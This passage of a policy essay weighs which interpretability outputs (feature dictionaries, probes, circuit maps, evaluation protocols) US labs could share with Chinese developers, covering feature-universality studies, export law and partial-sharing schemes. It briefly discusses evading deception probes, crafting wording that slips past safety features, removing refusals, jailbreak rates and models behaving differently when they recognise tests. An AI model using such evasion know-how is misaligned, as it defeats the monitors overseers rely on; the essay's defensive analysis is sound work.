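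A month later, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied how many features could be active on each token of a small Pythia model. When 64 could be active, about 64% of features recurred across all three seeds. That share fell to 56% with a limit of 128 and to 3% with a limit of 256. At 256, 69% of the features were never active, but even among the rest only about 16% recurred.

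These percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different models and matching rules. For example, Lim and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is less strict than requiring both the encoder and decoder to match.

### Is the instability in the model or in the tool?

If two SAEs trained on the same frozen model find different features, the difference must come from the SAEs, because the model hasn't changed. The SAEs may have missed features that are really there. Or parts of the model may have no single correct division into features, in which case even a perfect tool would divide them arbitrarily.

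In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in 75% of the others. Many features recurred in almost every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions. They were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair, but removing the stable features still did far more damage. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. About 39% of their labels referred to fragments of words, compared with 11% for the stable features.

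However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE, even though the individual directions differed. Suppose a model uses a three-dimensional region. One SAE might describe it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another includes a feature that points equally along all three. That feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the first SAE's features, so it counts as unmatched even though both SAEs describe the same region.

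This explanation suggests that some matches may be accidents too, because any direction in a crowded region will have another close to it. Lim and colleagues checked this and found that matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had almost no correlation. The matches therefore seem genuine, though Lim and colleagues note that they did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output.

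Most of the instability therefore seems to come from the tool, or from trying to divide some regions into separate features at all, so a low number of matches between two models is weak evidence that the models differ. If two dictionaries of the same model share 30% of their features, we should not expect dictionaries of an American and a Chinese model to share 90%. A joint dictionary avoids this problem, but it can exaggerate how similar the models are because it makes them share features.

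### Similar reading, different reasoning

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides stronger evidence against universality. Usama and Chang gave 16 models from eight families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, 800 reasoning questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could tell whether the answer would be correct. The similarity between the models' activations, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

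Usama and Chang conclude that language models read their input in similar ways but reason differently. They expect findings about how models process input, such as induction heads, to carry over between models, but they expect most findings about reasoning in late layers not to. If they are right, this would help a laboratory that wants to protect circuit maps of its model's unusual skills.

These two numbers probably overstate the contrast. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score may reflect the shared transformer design rather than anything the models have learned. Another analysis in the same paper gives 0.917 for deep layers, so the 0.274 seems to depend on which layers the researchers count as deep. Low similarity in activations also doesn't prove that two models reason differently, since they could follow the same steps and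 store the results differently. Ognev and colleagues took activations from about 85% of the way through each model and still found many shared features.

Similarity across the whole space is also in doubt. According to Lim and colleagues, Fabian Gröger and others found in 2026 that most of it disappears after calibration, a correction for the similarity that would arise anyway, but that agreement about which items are close neighbours remains.

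Usama and Chang also ran a test that bears more directly on computation. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that such probes rely on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. The models apparently share some information about correctness but make little use of it.

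Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong, except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the ones they got right. The CKA in mathematics was 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so successful models end up with similar methods, but they call for independent tests of this idea. If they are right, a capable rival would learn little from a map of a skill with only one good method, because its own models would probably learn that method anyway. It could learn more from a map of a skill with many possible methods, though such a map might be harder to apply to a different model.

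### Translating without access to both models

Chen and colleagues could translate between models because they had activations from both for the same text. In the toy example, the lease and the football report are enough to work out that the axes have been swapped. For a real layer with 4,000 numbers, a rival would need activations for at least 4,000 tokens, and in practice many more. That is not much text, but outsiders can't run a secret model to record its activations, and this is what protects it. Ognev and colleagues also needed Hunyuan's activations to attach it to their shared dictionary.

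In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that matching pairs are not always necessary. They worked with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a whole passage and that search engines use to find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each of two models, with each model given different texts, and learns to convert both kinds into a common form and back.

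During training, a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, which pushes the translations to resemble real ones. Other parts of the training ensure that an embedding returns to its starting point when translated and then translated back, and that distances between passages stay about the same. The training uses no information about which embeddings belong together.

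The correct match for a translated embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. Performance was much less reliable on text unlike the training data. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 84% on familiar kinds of text to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem with simpler, linear translations.

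These experiments used text embeddings, so they don't show whether the method would work on a dictionary. A rival that received a dictionary would have up to millions of directions from the secret model, and could compare them with a dictionary of its own model. But a dictionary's directions come from an SAE rather than a sample of the model's activations. Even two dictionaries of the same model differ considerably, so the rival would be trying to align two sets that don't fully correspond. The embedding models were also small, with 109 to 278 million parameters in the main experiments.

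Labels could make the rival's task easier. If both dictionaries have a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", the rival can pair the two directions. With enough pairs, it could fit a translation without running the secret model. No source here tests this, and inaccurate labels would make the translation less reliable, but the possibility is a reason not to release labels and directions together.

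Detailed circuit maps could also give the rival the matching pairs it otherwise lacks. If a map lists how active every feature was on a known prompt, anyone with the directions can use the decoder formula to rebuild the model's approximate activations. A laboratory might approve the map and the dictionary separately and overlook what they reveal together.

Even a good translation would mostly let the rival use the foreign dictionary on its own model, and it could train its own SAE for that model instead. The more immediate danger from vec2vec is to privacy. Jha and colleagues showed that someone with stolen embeddings could translate them and learn about the original documents, such as the topic of an email. A laboratory that shares raw activations from private conversations might expose those conversations in the same way.

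### Why similarity both lowers and raises the risk

If models share most of their concepts, a rival learns less from a dictionary of another model's features, because it can find the same features in its own model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret model's dictionary has 100,000 features and 70% have counterparts in the rival's model. The competitive value lies in whichever of the other 30,000 support unusual abilities.

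There may be very few of these. If 27,000 of the 30,000 features would also be missing from a second SAE trained on the same secret model, they probably reflect one SAE's training run more than the model. The laboratory would then have 3,000 features to review closely. It can sort the features itself because it can run both its secret model and open-weight ones. It could train a second SAE on the secret model, see which features recur, and check which of those have no counterpart in the best open-weight models.

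We can't assume that a feature is valuable because it has no counterpart in other models, or harmless because it has one. An unusual ability could come from the way a model combines ordinary features. Ognev and colleagues found modest correlations for the roles of shared features, which fits this possibility. A high overlap between dictionaries would therefore be weak evidence that circuit maps are safe to share.

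Similarity also raises the risk, because a discovery about one model is more likely to apply to others. If a laboratory learns how its model keeps track of a long plan, a rival with a similar model could use the insight at once. An attacker could also study an open-weight model to find wording that doesn't activate its features for dangerous requests, then try that wording on a secret model through a chat window. Of these results, the one on steering vectors is closest to such a transfer. The vectors worked unevenly even within a single model family, but an attacker can try many times and needs only some attempts to succeed.

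Similarity between models weakens the main argument for sharing demonstrations on open-weight models. If an open-weight model is very similar to a laboratory's secret one, a demonstration on the first also describes the second, at least in part. A laboratory that publishes a way to bypass Llama's refusals may also be revealing how to bypass those of its own model.

Let $u$ be the probability that a finding carries over to a model the rival cares about, and $r$ the probability that the rival would have made the finding anyway if it does carry over. Sharing gives the rival something new and useful with a probability of

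$$u\,(1 - r)$$

Greater similarity between models increases $u$, but it probably increases $r$ too, because the rival has more chances to discover the same thing in its own models or in public ones. In an invented example, strong similarity might mean $u = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, which makes $u(1-r)$ equal to 0.18. Little similarity might mean 0.1 and 0.1, which gives 0.09, and partial similarity might mean 0.5 and 0.3, which gives 0.35. Partial similarity could therefore be the riskiest case, because many findings carry over but the rival might not make them itself. Other numbers could change this order. If a discovery takes rare skill or a very large experiment, $r$ may stay low even when the models are very similar.

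### Each kind of output under strong, partial and weak universality

Under strong universality, models would share concepts, geometry and computation. Under partial universality, they would share many concepts and some geometry but often compute differently. Under weak universality, they would have little in common beyond what their design and training text impose. The evidence best fits partial universality. It is strongest for common concepts in small models and weakest for reasoning, and very little of it covers the secret frontier models that matter most. The table's entries are inferences from these studies.

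| Output | Strong | Partial | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods demonstrated on open-weight models | The results may also describe the secret model | The method carries over, and some results do | Only the method carries over |
| Negative results | A failure probably applies to every model | A rival should repeat the test | A failure may apply to one model only |
| Aggregate findings | A rival can estimate them from open-weight models | They give a rough guide to other models | They describe only the models tested |
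| Evaluation protocols | Probes might work across models after translation | The procedure carries over, and each side fits its own probes | Even the procedure may need changes |
| Safety-feature taxonomies | A rival can find the same features, and so can an attacker | Many labels carry over, but their effects may not | Labels say little about other models |
| Frontier-model dictionaries | Mostly redundant, apart from rare features | Partly redundant, and partly translatable | Unique, but nearly useless without the model |
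| Circuit maps | A map is a guide to other models too | Early steps carry over better than later ones | A map describes one model's method |

The table adds one check to the earlier advice on methods. Before a laboratory shares a demonstration of a technique that weakens an open-weight model's safeguards, it should try the technique on its secret model. If it works there, the laboratory should treat the demonstration as a finding about the secret model, even though it came from the open-weight one. Methods that don't affect safeguards don't need this test.

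Negative results and evaluation protocols become more useful to share as models become more alike, because the other side can apply them with fewer changes. If American researchers find that a deception probe fails on translated text, Chinese developers have more reason to check their own probes. Sharing that result helps both countries, unless people could also learn from it how to evade a monitor in use.

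Similarity between models mainly makes it less useful to keep aggregate findings secret. A laboratory may decline to say how often its model recognises that it is being tested, but a rival can measure this in several open-weight models and make a reasonable guess. The exact figure could still be sensitive if it is far from that guess.

The more universal the features in a safety-feature taxonomy are, the less a rival learns from it and the more useful it is to an attacker who wants to practise on an open-weight model. Broad category names are safe to share whichever version of universality holds. Examples of requests that the features fail to detect need more care under strong universality, because several companies' models may have the same gap, and fixing it in one would not protect the others.

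The advice to withhold the directions of a secret model's dictionary holds whether universality is weak or strong, because they would still help someone who stole the model's parameters. A rival can hardly use the directions if universality is weak, even though it could not have found them itself, and it has less need of them if universality is strong.

Whether models compute alike matters more for circuit maps than for other findings. A map of planning or programming in a secret model could guide a rival's research if the rival's model works the same way, though a capable rival might then find the circuit without the map. If the models compute differently, the rival could not find the circuit in its own model and might not be able to copy it either. To test a particular map, the laboratory can look for the same circuit in the strongest open-weight models, including Chinese ones. If the circuit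 is there, the laboratory loses little by sharing the map. If it is missing, the open-weight models may lack the skill or may do the same task in another way, and only a missing skill is a strong reason to keep the map secret.

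## How could a government or a laboratory decide what to release?

The closest precedent for giving a rival a safety tool without the secrets around it comes from nuclear weapons. A Permissive Action Link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, when it kept many warheads at bases in allied countries and officials worried that someone there might seize one. The United States also shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. It had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer would probably have fired at the United States, and the locks would not make those weapons more powerful.

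In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why simple safety devices were easier to share than complex ones. An engineer could describe the principle of a basic PAL without describing the warhead. More complex devices are integrated into the weapon's design, so it is hard to explain them without revealing details of the weapon.

Interpretability outputs differ in much the same way. A method for fitting a probe resembles the basic PAL, because a Chinese laboratory can use it on its own models without learning anything about an American one. The settings of a live monitor are more like a lock built into one warhead, because they are specific to the system being monitored.

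The comparison fails in other respects, most of which call for more caution with AI. A PAL's protection lies largely in its code, which the owner can change if it leaks, but a probe has no separate code. Someone who knows the probe's weights and threshold can look for wording that gets past it, and replacing it may not help much, because a new probe fitted to the same model may well end up with a similar direction. Anyone with a chat window can try to defeat a monitor, whereas defeating a PAL required reaching the weapon first. Engineers can test whether a lock holds, but a deception probe always misses some lies, so a recipient who trusts it too much could end up less safe than before.

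Exchanges of this kind can also end for political reasons. From 1994, American nuclear weapons scientists worked with Chinese colleagues on keeping nuclear material secure, mostly discussing procedures and general techniques rather than specific designs. The programme ended in 1999, amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen warhead secrets. The two countries later opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation in Washington, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement there too. Experts still met there unofficially in July 2026. If the same could happen to talks on AI, it makes sense to start with outputs that remain useful after contact stops. For example, a Chinese laboratory can keep using a recipe it has received, whereas an arrangement to answer each other's questions is useless if one side stops replying.

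### What American export law allows

A US laboratory must also check whether it may legally share an output. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not apply to technology or software that counts as published, meaning that anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Published material includes papers, talks at open conferences and code that anyone can download.

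The regulations also exempt the products of fundamental research. This is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university team that intends to publish and is free to do so can discuss unfinished results with a colleague in Beijing. A company that keeps a dictionary as a trade secret can't use either exemption.

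Conversations inside the United States can count as exports too. If a laboratory in San Francisco shows unpublished source code to a visiting Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, unless the visitor is a permanent US resident. The laboratory needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to China.

Under these rules, a laboratory may need permission to give a tool privately to one Chinese company, but not to publish it for everyone in the world. Publication is therefore often the simplest way to share a harmless method with a rival. But a laboratory can't assume that releasing something sensitive is wise just because it is legal.

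The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it applied to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, exempted published weights, and did not necessarily cover a model's architecture. An SAE's parameters are not part of the model it describes, so even this rule would probably not have covered SAE dictionaries.

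The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the regulations. The department formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of a new rule on advanced chips, described in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury had predicted that a formal rescission could restore the earlier regulations, which had no separate entry for model weights. The special control on weights therefore appears to be gone.

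But the government can still act without a published rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter exempted some trusted partners two weeks later. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, but Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American institutions later that month. The department could presumably use a similar letter to restrict a description of a model's internals.

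Export regulations apply to unpublished research tools, such as a company's private software for training SAEs. But no entry on the control list appears to name interpretability tools, so a laboratory could probably send one to most Chinese recipients without a licence. It would need a licence if the recipient works for military intelligence or is on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which even ordinary American goods can't be sent without one. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the Beijing developer now known as Z.ai, to the list in January 2025.

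The new chip rule could also affect joint research. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of computing power. That is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Training SAEs on a small open-weight model would take far fewer chips, but WilmerHale explains that the threshold counts all the computing power these companies use at the data centre and at any others linked to it. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the details may change.

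### Five ways to share part of a dictionary

When the law permits an exchange but the full output is too sensitive, a laboratory can share part of it. For example, an American laboratory might have a dictionary of four million features from one layer of a secret model, with a label, example passages and a direction for each. Chinese testers who suspect that their own models behave better when they recognise a test might want to know how the laboratory found the features involved in recognising tests.

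| Form of sharing | What the Chinese testers get | What the laboratory keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on an open-weight model | A new dictionary of that model, and practice in making one | The whole original dictionary |
| Category names | A list such as "recognising tests" and "concealing actions" | Individual labels, examples, directions and the number of features |
| Answers to agreed questions | A few facts about the features, as yes-or-no answers or ranges | Everything the answers don't imply |
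| Delayed release | The whole dictionary, but later | Nothing in the end |
| Release to a neutral body | That body's conclusions | The dictionary itself, unless the body leaks it |

Joint work protects the dictionary best and probably helps the testers most, because they leave with something they can run. But the American researchers' experience with the secret model can show in how they search. If they skip the first forty layers and go straight to one kind of prompt, their Chinese colleagues may guess where the features are in that model. The two teams could prevent this by agreeing on a search plan beforehand and working through every layer in order.

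Category names reveal very little as long as the laboratory leaves out how many features each category has. If flattery had 300 features and network intrusion had 9,000, readers might conclude that the developer had trained the model on a lot of hacking data. Omitting a category can reveal just as much. If a laboratory reports on 29 of 30 agreed categories but declines to discuss biology, it draws attention to biology. The laboratory should settle the list with the other side before either looks at its own feature dictionary, and then report on every category that remains.

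Answers to agreed questions can leak more than they seem to. If a rival believes that the layer's width is a multiple of 128 and at most 32,768, there are 256 possibilities. Each yes-or-no answer can halve that number, so eight well-chosen questions are enough to find the exact width, since $2^8 = 256$. Nobody would ask about the width that directly, but questions about memory use or file size could serve the same purpose. Fixing the list in advance lets the laboratory review all the questions together before answering any of them, though it doesn't reduce how much eight answers can reveal.

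The questions also reveal what the testers are worried about. Some Americans see this as one reason to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said dialogue helps Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and suggested that Washington might exploit the vulnerabilities. Chinese testers who know this may prefer to ask only general questions.

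They also have to decide whether to believe the answers. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency looked for a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the shape of the component inside. They developed instruments that measured the radiation behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a red or green light. They demonstrated prototypes but never used them for real inspections.

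A similar arrangement for a dictionary might use a program that both sides have examined. The program would run the agreed prompts through the secret model, check whether a particular feature was active, and output only yes or no. The Chinese side would still need some assurance that the laboratory had loaded the right model. The laboratory could also publish a hash of the dictionary before it received the questions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. An inspector who saw the dictionary years later could then check that nobody had altered it, but could not tell from the hash whether it was accurate.

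The hard part of delaying release is choosing how long to wait. In May 2026, American government evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, and in July they rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model from six months earlier, according to National Law Review. If those estimates are right, a dictionary released after a year would describe a model that Chinese developers had already roughly matched.

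The dictionary's directions might still work on newer American models derived from the old model, so the laboratory would have to check this before release. The testers would also spend the year's delay using tests they couldn't rely on. The laboratory could reduce this problem by giving them the warning at once and the dictionary later. It should also set the release date in advance, because a sudden postponement would suggest that a newer model had the same features.

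A neutral body needs access to the model as well as the dictionary, since the directions are of little use without the model's activations. The laboratory could let the body's staff run tests on its premises and take away only their conclusions. A body that worked with both countries could also report which of the agreed categories it had found in both sides' models. But if it held copies of both dictionaries, each country's spies would have a reason to target it. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to do this work, but Beijing may not regard an institute run by a close American ally as neutral.

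A laboratory can combine these forms. For this dictionary, it could provide the category names now, work with the testers on an open-weight model over the following months, and release the directions only if it publishes the secret model's parameters.

### How much exchange people on both sides would accept

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue for technical exchange, starting from the weakness of Chinese safeguards. In US government tests, standard jailbreaks got harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American models. Knight and Singer suggest that the two countries discuss how to organise tests, such as how to set up red teams to try to break a model's safety controls and how to run laboratory studies with harmless substitutes for dangerous substances. Each country would keep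 its specific tactics and findings to itself.

This is close to sharing an evaluation's procedure without its test items. But Knight and Singer would rule out discussing safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings, because doing so might reveal proprietary methods that could make a rival's models more capable. Applied to all of interpretability, their limit would exclude probes, steering and circuit maps. Their reason is good for secret models but much weaker for published methods demonstrated on open-weight models such as Gemma or Qwen. A limit covering only unpublished methods and the internals of secret models would address the same worry and allow more findings to be shared.

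Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more willing to share techniques. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and the two exchange useful practices without a binding agreement. For example, he says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If a technical exchange is too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

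The principle is sensible, but it's hard to turn into a test because safety and capability have no common unit. For example, Alibaba's training with safety features cut wrongful refusals but let harmful requests through slightly more often. Reviewers might disagree about whether that improved safety training or made the product more useful with slightly worse safeguards. The percentages could also differ between the leader and the follower.

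Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. He thinks officials can often tell from a serious conversation whether their counterparts have put thought and effort into a risk, even if they can't tell whether they will act on it. Interpretability would be a good subject for such conversations, because an engineer who can explain why a probe failed on translated text has almost certainly tried one, whereas an official's claim that China monitors its models for deception reveals very little. Sheehan also warns against treating safety as something China could trade for looser chip controls, and notes that future safety breakthroughs may come from Chinese researchers, in which case Americans would want access to them.

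These conversations need technical experts. Knight and Singer attribute the failure of the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, partly to Washington sending technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats. They recommend including specialists from outside government who have close ties to it, such as researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, would rely on technical experts within the two governments. They compare this to the Cold War, when American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection methods for arms control.

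Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who doubted that the relationship could support much more than September's modest results, also argues that cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, he still accepted that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His doubts are mainly about how much the two countries can exchange, so they are a reason to begin with outputs that can be shared with almost no downside and to leave access to secret models for much later, if ever.

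Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, wants the two countries to develop common terms for AI risks without sharing model parameters or core technology. He would probably count a frontier model's dictionary as core technology, but a list of category names with agreed definitions is almost exactly what he asks for. The list would also fit within Knight and Singer's limits, since neither side would have to explain how its models work. Common terms therefore look easiest to agree on, though they would improve anyone's tests less than a shared method would.

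### Should every item have its own review?

Someone could object that sorting outputs into categories is too crude. A category such as "methods" includes both a routine way to train SAEs and a new technique for removing refusals, so a rule that allows the release of the first would also allow the release of the second. On this view, a laboratory should review each item separately.

The examples are real, so some individual review is necessary, but reviewing every item is impractical for the largest outputs. At one minute per feature, a person would need almost 67,000 hours, or about 33 years of full-time work, to read the labels of the invented dictionary. A language model could read them much faster, but any mistakes in the labels would carry over into its review.

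Case-by-case decisions also leak information. If a laboratory reviews its circuit maps one at a time and releases all of them except the one about long programming tasks, a rival who knows which maps exist can tell which one matters. If the laboratory has a standing rule against releasing any map of programming or planning, a rival learns much less about a particular model from its refusal.

Without a rule that favours release in ordinary cases, the safest decision for a reviewer is nearly always to refuse. An official who approves a release that later helps an attacker may lose their job, but nobody notices when an official withholds a finding that would have made Chinese models safer.

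Governments already combine the two approaches in handling secrets. American agencies write classification guides, which list in advance what kinds of facts about a programme are secret, and officials then apply them to individual documents. A laboratory could likewise use categories to set a default and decide who must approve exceptions. For example, a published method might be shared unless a reviewer objects within two weeks, while the directions of a secret model would be withheld unless senior staff and the government both agreed to release them. Reviewers could use the five questions to spot exceptions, such as a method that makes refusals easier to remove.

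The laboratory and the government would each have to answer some of those questions. The laboratory knows what an output reveals about its model and whether a safeguard depends on it. Intelligence agencies may know better whether a Chinese developer already has the same finding, and they may know of attacks that the laboratory hasn't seen. If an agency can't explain its objection without exposing a source, it can ask the laboratory to wait, but it should set a date for reviewing the case. Otherwise a temporary objection could keep a useful safety method secret for years after Chinese researchers had published it.
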